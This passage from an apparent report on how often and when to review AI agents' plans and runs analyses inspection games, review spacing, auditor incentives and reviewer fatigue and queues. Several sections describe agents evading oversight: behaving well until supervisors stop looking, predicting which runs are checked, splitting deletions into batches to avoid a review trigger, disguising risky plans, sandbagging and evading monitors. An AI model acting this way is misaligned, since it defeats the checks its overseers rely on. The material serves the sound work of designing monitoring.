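Pr(B) is the probability that the road has failed by the time the traveller reaches B. The repaired plan is the detour. The value after failure is what the traveller can still achieve after encountering the obstruction.

The same formula works for the file store. Suppose the agent will reorganise some folders on Monday and delete the originals on Tuesday, which is safe only if the archive holds complete copies. The chance that the archive is damaged is 6% on Monday and 10% by Tuesday. Making new copies adds 10 hours if the company discovers the damage just before the deletion, but missing the damage loses it 100 hours. Checking on Tuesday therefore saves an average of 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9 hours and takes 1 hour.

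A Monday check would be worthwhile on its own, but not if the company is going to check on Tuesday anyway. If new copies would take only 8 hours on Monday, a Monday check alone would be worth 0.06 × (100 − 8), or about 5.5 hours. With the Tuesday check already planned, the Monday check saves only 3 hours, 2 of copying and 1 for the Tuesday check, in 6% of runs. That is 0.18 hours on average, far less than the hour the Monday check takes.

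A later check can thus make an earlier one worthless, unless finding a problem late is much worse than finding it early. If discovering a damaged archive on Tuesday meant redoing Monday's work, and so losing 40 hours instead of 10, the Monday check would save nearly 2 hours on average, and the company should do both checks.

#### Solving the whole schedule

Boutilier uses a partially observable Markov decision process to make these choices together. It models a series of decisions by someone who can't see the true state of the world and has to act on probabilities, in this case the probability that each precondition holds.

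Before each step, the agent decides which preconditions to check. It updates its probabilities using the reports, allowing for false alarms and missed failures. It then either continues with the plan or abandons it for the best alternative. If it continues, the probabilities change again, because a road may close or a traffic jam may clear during the step.

The calculation works backwards from the last step. One of Boutilier's test problems is a three-step plan worth 20 if it succeeds. At the third step, abandoning the plan is worth 4 and failing is worth 2. If *b* is the chance that the last precondition holds, continuing is worth 20*b* + 2(1 − *b*), which is more than 4 when *b* is above 1/9. Once the agent knows the best choice for every *b*, it can calculate the value of a report just before the third step, then whether to take the second step, and so on back to the start.

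The number of combinations makes the problem hard to solve exactly. A plan with *n* preconditions that can each hold or fail has 2*ⁿ* possible states and as many combinations of checks. Solving the three-step problem exactly took 2.7 hours on a 550 MHz computer. Boutilier stopped trying to solve another three-step problem after more than 21 hours without a solution.

He therefore proposes shortcuts. In naive policy combination, the agent solves a separate problem for each precondition, assuming that no other precondition can fail. It checks every precondition for which the solution is to check, and it abandons the plan if the solution for any precondition is to abandon it. This method took less than 6 seconds for the three-step problem, and it can also handle plans with hundreds of steps.

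This method can overlook small risks that add up. If ten independent preconditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the risk from each may be too small to justify abandoning the plan, but the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. An improved version, value-adjusted policy combination, accounts for later failures by working back from the last step and lowering the estimated value of continuing.

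Boutilier compared both methods with the exact solution from 1,331 starting points, one for each combination of the three probabilities in steps of 0.1. On average, the naive method lost 4.9% of the best achievable value and the adjusted method lost 4.7%. Their worst losses were 16.6% and 14.2%, respectively. The naive method made no wrong decisions when every precondition had at least a 90% chance of holding.

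These results are encouraging for plans that are likely to work, but they come from one three-step problem, the only one he could solve exactly. On a five-step problem, he could only compare the shortcuts with each other. When the probabilities were between 0.8 and 0.9, the adjusted method did nearly 11% better than the naive method on average and up to 28.5% better, so the naive method can do badly even when each precondition is fairly likely to hold. Both methods assume that preconditions fail independently, which would be wrong for two archives on the same server.

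### Should the gaps between reviews grow?

Boutilier gives each check a fixed cost, but reviewing a report or a web page takes longer as it grows. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that produces a piece of work in a fixed number of stages and a person who knows the desired result and reviews the work a few times along the way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap before each review in the best schedule is at least as long as the gap before the previous one. They call this the nonuniformity principle.

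The main assumptions are:

- What later stages need to achieve doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
- The expected error in new work grows with the number of stages since the last review, in the same way at every point in the job.
- At each review, the agent can revise everything it has produced. This reduces the error in the newly reviewed stages to a fixed fraction of what it was.
- Reviews cost more later in the job, because there is more to read.

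The gaps grow because of the last assumption. With three reviews, adding a stage before the first gives the reviewer an extra stage to read at all three, while adding one between the second and third gives the reviewer more to read only at the third. If reviewing takes negligible effort, the best gaps differ by at most one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough with the number of stages to read, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

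Reviewers sometimes need to read only what has changed since the previous review. The total amount they read then depends only on when the final review takes place, so nearly equal gaps between reviews are again best, in line with the interval rule. This applies to a company that checks a log of newly filed documents, but usually not to one that edits a growing report.

The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after the last review. Luo and Ding suggest putting the last review at the end of the job and using the principle to place the earlier ones.

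#### The experiments

Luo and Ding tested five ways of scheduling three reviews, as well as no review, on two ten-stage tasks. In one, an AI agent wrote the "related work" sections of 40 research papers, one paragraph at a time, using only each paper's title and abstract. In the other, an agent built ten web pages section by section from a short prompt.

The "human" reviewers were also AI models. For the papers, the reviewer could compare the draft with the published section. For the web pages, it had a document, hidden from the agent, that described the intended design. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. The reading load is the average number of tokens in the drafts under review for the papers, and the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place for the web pages.

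| Reviews after stages | Gaps before reviews | Paper sections: quality | Paper sections: reading load | Web pages: quality | Web pages: reading load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
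| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Reviews clearly helped, but the evidence on spacing is weaker. For the paper sections, the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, so they may not differ in quality. The late reviews required 60% more reading than reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, for practically the same score.

Timing made more difference for the web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored more than a point higher than late reviews and required less than half as much reading. But they beat the nearly even schedule by only 0.18 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 did worse than the nearly even schedule, although the gaps between them widen more.

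The nearly even schedule has gaps of 2, 3 and 3, which never shrink, so it fits the principle. Only the schedule with all its reviews near the end violates it. The experiments are therefore good evidence against leaving an agent alone for seven stages and then reviewing it three times in a row, but they can't show that growing gaps are better than equal ones.

They also can't show that later reviews take longer, because both measures of reading load increase with the amount of work produced so far. A company could check this by timing its own reviewers.

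### Checks before irreversible steps

A common-sense alternative is to check just before the agent does something it can't undo. Boutilier similarly suggests in his conclusion that the agent could save computation by monitoring only at critical points, after which abandoning the plan becomes very costly.

Suppose a file-store job has ten stages. In each of the first eight, the agent picks files to delete and has a 2% chance of making a mistake. It deletes all the picked files in stage 9 and tidies up in stage 10. Each mistake not corrected before the deletion wastes 100 hours. A review finds every mistake made so far and takes 0.2 hours for each completed stage. Suppose also, for now, that correcting a mistake before the deletion takes no time.

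| Reviews after stages | Reading time, in hours | Average loss from mistakes, in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 2.8 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 8 only | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 gave the highest score for the paper sections, but here only having no review is worse. The last review comes just after the deletion, too late to correct any mistakes it finds from stages 5 to 8.

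Which of the two kinds of advice applies depends on whether the agent can revise everything it has already produced. It can fix a mistake in the third paragraph of a draft after writing the ninth, but it can't undo deleted files, sent emails or completed payments. If the company uses the holding folder for deleted files, it becomes reasonable again to assume that the agent's work can be revised, and the exact timing of the review matters much less.

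Boutilier's point about earlier checks also holds in the table, where a single review after stage 8 is better than any schedule that adds earlier ones. Early reviews are worthwhile only if they do something the later one can't, such as clearing up a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of the work. Suppose correcting a mistake takes 5 hours, and a review after stage 1 would halve the chance of a mistake in each of the next seven stages. That review would save an average of 0.35 hours of corrections and take 0.2 hours, so the company should add it.

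Reviews after stages 1 and 8 leave gaps of 1 and 7 stages, which the nonuniformity principle allows. But the best schedule can violate the principle when a run has several irreversible steps. Suppose instead that the agent deletes one batch of files in stage 7, chooses a second batch in stage 8, and deletes it in stage 9. If we again ignore correction time, the best schedule is to review after stages 6 and 8, which leaves gaps of 6 and 2 stages and so violates the principle. Skipping the review after stage 8 would save 1.6 hours of reading but lose an average of 2 hours to mistakes in the second batch.

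The company may be able to avoid the extra review by reordering the work. If the agent can hold the first batch until stage 9 and delete both batches together, one review after stage 8 covers both and takes 1.6 hours, instead of 2.8 hours for two reviews.

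## What changes when the agent responds to being watched?

The calculations so far assume that monitoring does not affect *p*, the chance that a plan is risky. But if an agent takes possible observation into account when choosing a plan, *p* depends partly on how often the principal looks.

### The office robot's choice

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, modeled the coffee-and-parcel delivery as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The supervisor decides whether to read the plan, watch the execution or do neither, without knowing whether the robot has chosen one tray or two trips. The journal version of the paper is *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2025).

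The robot's costs have three parts. Planning costs 3.54 for one tray and 3.8 for two trips, and execution costs 10 or 14. If the supervisor refuses the plan or stops the run, the robot also incurs a penalty of 20 for not finishing the job. A refused plan has no execution cost, while a run stopped midway has an execution cost of 3 for the part completed.

The supervisor bears a cost for observing the plan or the run, and a further cost if she intervenes. Reading the one-tray plan costs 0.885 and reading the two-trip plan costs 0.95, because Zahedi and colleagues assume that a plan that takes longer to make also takes longer to read. Watching both trips costs 8. Watching a one-tray run costs 1.5, because a worried supervisor would watch only until the robot tries to put both things on the tray. Refusing a plan adds an inconvenience cost of 0.95, and stopping a run adds 8, because she then has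 to get the robot to do the job the safe way.

For a worried supervisor, the total costs are:

| Robot's plan | She reads the plan | She watches the run | She doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray | Robot 23.54, supervisor 1.835 | Robot 26.54, supervisor 9.5 | Robot 13.54, supervisor 20 |
| Two trips | Robot 17.8, supervisor 0.95 | Robot 17.8, supervisor 8 | Robot 17.8, supervisor 0 |

These numbers combine planning time, wear on the robot and the supervisor's effort, using weights the researchers chose. The resulting percentages illustrate the method and don't describe real robots.

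If the supervisor never looks, the robot does best with one tray. But if the robot always uses one tray, she does best to read the plan. If she always reads it, the robot does best with two trips, and if it always makes two trips, she does best not to look. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better to switch, so the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the same circle in the simplest inspection game, where it arises because the interests of an inspector and someone who may break the law conflict. A relaxed supervisor has no such conflict with the robot, so there is a stable outcome in which she doesn't look and the robot uses one tray.

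### How often the supervisor has to look

The worried supervisor can get out of the circle by checking plans or runs at random. If nobody looks, using one tray instead of making two trips saves the robot 4.26 (17.8 − 13.54). If she reads the plan and refuses it, the robot ends up 10 worse off than if she hadn't looked. Two trips are therefore better for the robot if she reads more than 42.6% of its plans (4.26/10). Stopping the robot midway leaves it 13 worse off, so watching more than 32.8% of its runs (4.26/13) has the same effect.

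She can also use a mixture. Let *qN* be the chance that she doesn't look and *qE* the chance that she watches the execution. She reads the plan the rest of the time. One tray then costs the robot an average of

23.54(1 − *qE* − *qN*) + 26.54*qE* + 13.54*qN*.

Two trips always cost it 17.8. The robot makes two trips if the first figure is higher than the second, which simplifies to

10*qN* − 3*qE* − 5.74 < 0.

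Zahedi and colleagues call the line where the left-hand side equals zero the trust boundary. On the safe side of it, the supervisor can leave some runs unobserved and the robot still makes two trips every time. At the two ends of the line, her costs compare with constant observation as follows:

| Supervisor's policy | Share of runs | Average cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Read every plan | 100% | 0.95 |
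| Read plans at random | 42.6% | 0.40 |
| Watch every run | 100% | 8 |
| Watch runs at random | 32.8% | 2.62 |

The supervisor can deter the robot with fewer checks by watching it act than by reading its plans, because being stopped midway is worse for the robot than having its plan refused. But watching once costs the supervisor more than eight times as much as reading a plan. Combining the two costs more than reading alone and less than watching alone, so reading alone is the cheapest deterrent. Watching would be cheaper only if each check cost less than 1.3 times as much as reading a plan.

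In this model, falling just below the boundary greatly increases the supervisor's loss. If she reads 43% of plans, the robot always makes two trips and she loses about 0.41 on average. If she reads 42%, it always uses one tray and she loses about 12.4, mostly from the runs she doesn't see. So a supervisor who knows the robot's incentives only roughly should stay well above the boundary. If she read 60% of plans, she would lose 0.57, still much less than if she read them all.

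The boundary also depends on how much the robot gains by using one tray. If a longer corridor lowered the robot's payoff from making the second trip by 4, using one tray would leave it 8.26 better off, and the supervisor would have to read almost 83% of its plans.

The 42.6% figure applies only if the robot knows that its supervisor is worried. In the game it doesn't know, and the two types of supervisor are equally likely in the example. If the robot takes both types into account, a plan check lowers its payoff by only 5 on average, because half of all supervisors would approve the one-tray plan. A worried supervisor then has to read about 85% of plans to deter the robot.

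If fewer than 42.6% of supervisors were worried, the robot would do better to propose one tray every time and accept an occasional refusal, even if supervisors read every plan. Reading could still be useful because it would let a worried supervisor refuse the plan, but it would no longer change what the robot proposed.

The penalty for an unfinished job also affects how much plan reading is needed to deter the robot, because the robot doesn't make the trip if its plan is refused. With a penalty of 14 instead of 20, a refused one-tray plan would cost it 17.54, slightly less than making two trips, so no amount of plan reading would deter it. With a penalty of 30, reading 21.3% of plans would be enough.

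Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot carries out the plan it shows. If it could do otherwise, it would always show the two-trip plan, and reading the plan would deter nothing. The supervisor would have to watch about a third of the runs, raising her average cost from 0.40 to 2.62. Software that blocks departures from the approved plan might restore the value of reading it, at a lower cost than watching the runs.

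### How people choose without the formula

People don't easily find the boundary. In the first of two studies by Zahedi and colleagues, 32 graduate students divided an hour between monitoring the robot and paid grading, and they could see the costs for each combination of choices. The best policy was to monitor for 32.7% of the hour, just under 20 minutes. The study counted reading and watching as a single activity, so this figure corresponds to watching alone.

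In the first of five trials, 18 students were cautious and monitored more than they needed to. Nine took a risk by spending most of their time grading, and earned less because the robot chose the risky plan. Only five came close to the best policy.

After feedback, the students chose less extreme amounts of monitoring, and in the last two trials few monitored for less than 25% or more than 75% of the hour. But their choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.0052). About 15 students earned well on average but kept changing their policy, and lost heavily when they monitored too little.

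In the second study, 26 students played seven rounds in which they could stop monitoring at any step and label images for points. Half of them learned that they needed to monitor at least 10 of the safe plan's 29 steps to keep the robot safe. They stayed significantly closer to that number than the other half did (p = 0.0145). In the last round, only the students without the advice still differed significantly from the optimum. With 13 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the advised students had reached it.

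Students who didn't know the minimum also had good reason to watch for a few steps too many. Each extra step of monitoring lost a student about 7 points of labelling, but a round in which the robot took the risky plan because the student monitored too little lost them 200.

Both studies tested people, and the researchers set the robot's behaviour, so the results can't show how a real agent responds to monitoring. They do suggest that a company shouldn't expect staff to learn a good random checking rate from experience, especially when a single mistake could delete the accounts templates.

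### Checks that find nothing

Suppose the file-store agent can choose a quick, risky cleanup or a slower, safe one, and chooses the safe one if the company reads at least 40% of its plans. Reading 40% of the plans takes an average of 0.4 hours per job, and no plan is risky. If the company read none, every plan would be risky, and the company would have to use the 20-hour fallback.

Yet the manager already knows that each plan will be safe, so skipping any one reading would save an hour and do no harm, as long as the agent never found out. But a manager who reasons this way about every job will stop reading the plans, and the agent will go back to proposing risky ones.

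If the company can't bind itself and the agent knows it, the only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. The agent proposes a risky plan just often enough that the company does equally well whether or not it reads the plan. That requires 1 + 20*p* = 100*p*, so *p* is 0.0125, the same value at which reading first became worthwhile when the agent didn't respond. The company still reads 40% of plans, but its average loss is 1.25 hours per job instead of 0.4.

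The office example works the same way. Without commitment, the supervisor reads 42.6% of plans and the robot proposes one tray about 5% of the time. Her average cost is 0.99, slightly more than if she read every plan. Zahedi and colleagues reject this kind of equilibrium because the robot sometimes chooses the risky plan.

An inspector who commits to a schedule can improve the outcome without checking more often. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes this for inspections spread over several periods. The inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the game without commitment, but the other side now obeys the law with certainty as long as inspections remain. An earlier version (2014) credits the observation to Maschler and explains that only the inspector can make such a commitment, because someone with a legal duty to comply can't openly announce an intention to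 break the law.

The inspector can use a roulette wheel or another device whose probabilities others can verify. In the file store, software could select plans at random for review, and the company could assign the reading to someone who has set hours for it and no power to skip a plan.

The threat of inspection deters the agent only while inspections remain. If the company budgets 20 readings for 50 jobs and has used them all after job 40, an agent that can count them can propose risky plans for the last ten without being caught. The company can avoid this by giving each job an independent 40% chance of being read, though the number of readings will then vary.

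The company can also become inclined to read less when an agent has a good record. Zahedi and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot will behave safely until its supervisor stops looking, then exploit her trust when the stakes are high. Their model covers a single encounter, so it doesn't show how the supervisor should respond to a long run of safe plans. Reading at a constant rate would at least remove the reward for building up such a record.

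#### When it is better to wait

Waiting is sometimes better than committing in advance. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* considers enforcement that can repair harm as well as prevent it. An enforcer who commits first can influence how many people break the rules, but gives up the chance to adjust to the number who do.

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treated the inspector as the natural leader, the player who moves first. According to *Commitment versus Flexibility*, they dismissed the opposite order because an offender can't credibly commit to an illegal act. But an agent that submits a written plan has already moved, and the company can respond to what it sees. For example, if the number of files in the holding folder jumped one week, the company could read more plans and restore the files it needed. Responding afterward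 would be of little use if the agent deleted files permanently.

### Why harsher penalties may not reduce risk

Raising the office robot's penalty from 20 to 30 halves the reading needed for deterrence. For a supervisor who has committed herself, this cuts the average cost from 0.40 to 0.20. A supervisor who hasn't committed herself also reads half as often, but her average cost doesn't change, because the robot still proposes one tray 5% of the time. That percentage depends only on her own costs.

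*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI training. It starts from Gary Becker's 1968 theory that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper's game, one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The auditor has its own incentives, so a harsher penalty for bad answers can lead to fewer audits.

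In equilibrium, the audit rate is the answering model's gain from a bad answer divided by what it loses when an audit exposes one, as in the 4.26/10 for the office robot. The share of good answers depends on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 on every audit and loses another 2 when the audited answer is good, then 75% of answers are good, however severe the penalty for bad ones. If the auditor gained 100 for catching a bad answer, the share would rise to 97%.

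A company that can't commit to random readings might therefore do better to reward its reviewers for catching risky plans than to punish the agent more. But as plans become safer, reviewers have fewer chances to earn the reward, so the reward can't bring the share of risky plans to zero. Paying reviewers for every reading that the software selects avoids this problem.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who commits to inspecting a fixed percentage of delegated work, such as 10% of the code modules that pass a first test. In theory, by inspecting less and less often and paying proportionally more for inspected work that turns out well, she can come as close as she likes to the result she would get if inspection were free. The paper calls these contracts impractical because the largest possible payment grows without limit while the chance of receiving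 anything shrinks towards zero. The contracts would exceed any real budget and put off even a slightly risk-averse agent.

### A public rate and a secret draw

Random checks deter only if the agent can't tell which runs the principal will check. *Blindfold* (2026) credits this result to Gans and Holden, who studied agents that maximise their own utility. If the office supervisor reads 43% of plans but the robot can tell in advance which ones, it will make two trips when she will read the plan and use one tray the other 57% of the time. Her average cost would then be about 11.8 instead of 0.41.

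The company should therefore announce the reading rate but keep each draw secret until it is too late for the agent to respond. For a plan check, it can make the draw after the agent has submitted its plan. An execution watch is harder to hide because it must stay secret during the run, while the agent can still change what it does. Extra logging or slower approvals might reveal the watch. One remedy is to record every run in the same way and keep the agent from seeing whether anyone reads the record.

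Checks that depend on what the agent proposes can also be predictable. If the company reads only plans that delete more than 1,000 files, the agent could avoid review by splitting its cleanup into batches of 900. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The paper is mainly about secret coordination among several agents, which is harder to sustain when any of them might be audited.

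An automated monitor can check every run, but it deters an agent only to the extent that staff act on its alarms. The monitor described earlier flags 90% of risky plans and 5% of safe ones, so it would raise 500 alarms on 10,000 safe plans. If staff have time to investigate only 200 of them, a risky plan has a 36% chance of detection (90% of 40%), which is too low to deter an agent that is deterred only by a chance of 40% or more. Halving the false alarm rate would cut the number of alarms to 250 and raise the chance of detection to 72%.

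Overloaded reviewers can also lead the agent to propose more risky plans, which adds to the overload. If 5% of plans became risky, the original monitor would raise 925 alarms, and the same staff would catch fewer than 20% of the risky plans. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators and firms. It finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and that when human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

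### Do AI models respond to observation?

The office robot compares its costs exactly, but an AI model may not. There is evidence that models respond to observation in some way. *Blindfold* treats it as established that observation can change a model's behaviour and that models can pick up clues that they are in a test. It cites research on evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when pushed to do so, which also suggests that a model can adapt to monitoring.

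A model that behaves well whenever a task looks like a test may not be deterred by monitoring. It might ignore an announcement that someone will read 40% of its plans. The company would then need to know which clues the model responds to, and the trust boundary would be little help.

The model also needs something to lose. It loses no money when its plan is refused, but if it was trained to finish tasks, it may treat a refusal as a failure, much as the office robot does. Training can have a similar effect without any calculation by the model. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, alongside an auditor and kept adjusting the rewards, false answers on programming tasks fell by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. This shows that audits during training can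 shape behaviour, but not that the finished model would respond to the chance of an audit once deployed.

Monitoring could do harm if it teaches the agent to hide risks instead of avoiding them. With *p* = 0.1 and a reader who catches 60% of risky plans, the file-store company loses 6.2 hours per job. Suppose regular reading lowers *p* to 0.08, but the agent also learns to disguise its remaining risky plans so well that the reader catches only 30% of them. The loss rises to about 7.1 hours, even though fewer plans are risky.

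*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) uses 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government and research to assess how oversight is likely to change, and warns that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. When estimating the value of monitoring, a company that can't test how its own agent responds to being watched should probably count only the risky plans it expects to catch, and treat any deterrence as an extra benefit.

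### When the agent decides whether to ask

An agent that shares the principal's aims doesn't need deterring, but it still has to decide when to interrupt the principal. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision as a game in which the agent can act on its own or ask, and the principal can trust it or oversee it. Both choose at the same time, and the principal can change the agent's action only if the agent has asked.

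Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can't gain from acting more independently at the human's expense. One condition is that asking is a burden to the agent. Another is that the two sides' interests are aligned closely enough for a single shared quantity to track what either would gain by changing its behaviour. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements for the system's designer, and don't claim that they hold naturally.

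In one simulation, an agent had learned a route that later filled with lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and they reached the goal without a violation. Safety violations also fell in a second experiment with more realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. AI models played both the agent and the human, so it isn't clear how well real supervisors would learn the human's role.

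#### When asking doesn't help

Even a cooperative agent may not ask if it expects the human to ignore it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the floor can't see this, and the robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety compared with speed.

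For an operator who cares about safety, the grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grasp seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would allow it. If she treats a question from the robot as uninformative, she will still allow the grasp after the robot asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

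Such an operator would step in only if she already put the chance of a hazard above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. But if she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she should stop the grasp whenever it asks, regardless of her earlier estimate. After finding a hazard, the robot should ask if it thinks there is more than a 100/840 chance, about 0.12, that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop a hazardous grasp. In the example, it puts that chance at one half, and a shared understanding of what a question means is worth an average of 96 per grasp.

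The operator can also learn from experience. In Tong's example, one hazardous grasp would raise her estimate above 0.34 whatever the outcome, even if it was a normal pick followed by some instability, but the average loss would be 840. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore it this time, so that she takes the hazard seriously in the next round. Because the benefit comes later, the probability that she cares about safety must be somewhat higher for asking to be worthwhile. If a benefit in the next round counts for 90% of one now, the threshold rises from 0.12 to about 0.13.

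Tong's results are theoretical, and the simple thresholds assume that the operator can only accept the grasp or call it off. The file-store company can also read a plan when the agent asks. Suppose *p* is 0.05 and the agent asks about every risky plan and 10% of safe ones. If the company reads only those plans, it loses an average of about 1.1 hours per job, compared with 2 hours if it reads every plan and 5 if it reads none.

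This depends on the agent recognising its own risky plans. Relying on the agent's questions is better than reading everything only if it asks about more than 78% of them. If it asks about only 60%, the average loss rises to about 2.7 hours. An agent that doesn't know anyone needs the accounts templates would have no reason to ask before deleting them.

Above 78%, reading the plans the agent didn't ask about no longer catches enough to justify the time. The company may still want to read some of them at random if it isn't sure the agent shares its aims. An agent that asks only because someone might otherwise discover the risk would stop asking once it knew nobody read the other plans.

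## What does human review cost, and what does it catch?

In the file-store example so far, reading a plan takes one hour and catches a fixed share of the risky plans, however many plans the company reads. But human reviewers get tired and have other work to do, so giving them an extra plan to read can make them slower or less accurate on the other plans.

Suppose the company runs 40 cleanup jobs a week, each with a 5% chance of a risky plan, and has one reader. Her detection rate for the week starts at 90% and drops by 1.5 percentage points for each plan she reads. If she reads all 40, she catches 30% of the risky plans. Each reading takes 1 hour and saves an average of 1.2 hours, for a net gain of 8 hours a week. If she reads only 22 plans, picked at random, she catches 57% of the risky ones among them, and the net gain rises to about 28 hours. She also catches slightly more risky plans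 in total than she would by reading all 40.

The company should therefore judge one more reading by its effect on the whole week, including the risky plans that the reader will then miss in the rest of the pile. Comparing the average saving with the time a reading takes is the wrong test because it leaves out those missed plans.

### A reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a similar effect for coding agents. In the model, an automated guard gives every action a risk score and either lets it run or escalates it to a person. A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run or a tired person approves it.

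The dataset contains 125 actions, such as installing software, deploying code and deleting folders. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most of the 125 are hard cases, including disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Simple rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, each further review raises the chance of a miss by 2 percentage points, up to 80%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous action at the 45th review and an 80% chance from the 65th on.

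| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is less safe than letting the guard decide roughly a third of the actions alone. Turan stresses that this is a modelling result, not a study of people. It follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan adds that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model overestimates their accuracy. So much gets through even at the best setting because the guard was weak on these hard cases.

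People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of the "misses" in the table may therefore be differences of opinion about risk. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

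An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26% keeps the chance at zero until about 100 harmless actions. The file-store agent could also wear out its reviewer unintentionally by asking about every folder.

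### A reviewer with a queue

Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard queueing formula for the average wait when tasks arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn. If each review takes exactly an hour and the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of her time, a plan waits an average of ρ/[2(1 − ρ)] hours before she starts on it. That is half an hour if she is busy 50% of the time, 2 hours at 80% and 4.5 hours at 90%.

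An extra plan also delays the plans behind it. By the same formula, it adds 1.5 hours of waiting in total, including its own, when the reader is busy half the time and 49.5 hours when she is busy 90% of the time. If an hour of waiting is equivalent to 0.05 staff hours for the company, the heavier workload raises the total for a reading from about 1.1 staff hours to about 3.5. The lowest *p* at which a perfect reading is worthwhile then rises from 0.013 to 0.043.

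Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a sensible reviewer would respond. The reviewer glances at a piece of AI work and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. An hour of review costs θ, which covers the delay to everyone else. An error that escapes costs *K*, and reviewing for *r* hours cuts the remaining chance of an error to πe^(−κ*r*), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer should choose *r* to minimise

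θ*r* + π*K*e^(−κ*r*).

At the start, review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ*K*π per hour. Review is worth starting only if this rate is more than θ, so the reviewer should approve anything with π below θ/(κ*K*) without checking it. If π is higher, they should keep reviewing until the remaining risk falls to that threshold.

In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer's time more valuable. The error probability above which a draft gets reviewed rises from 0.106 to 0.329. Review time falls from 46 minutes to 13 for a draft with a 50% chance of an error, and from 31 minutes to none for a draft with a 30% chance.

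So scrutiny can fall when the work becomes riskier, even though nobody is careless. Telling this reviewer to be more thorough would only lengthen the queue. The model allows only reviewing a draft or passing it unread, but the file-store company can also refuse a plan unread. It should do that rather than let a plan with a 30% chance of being risky run unchecked.

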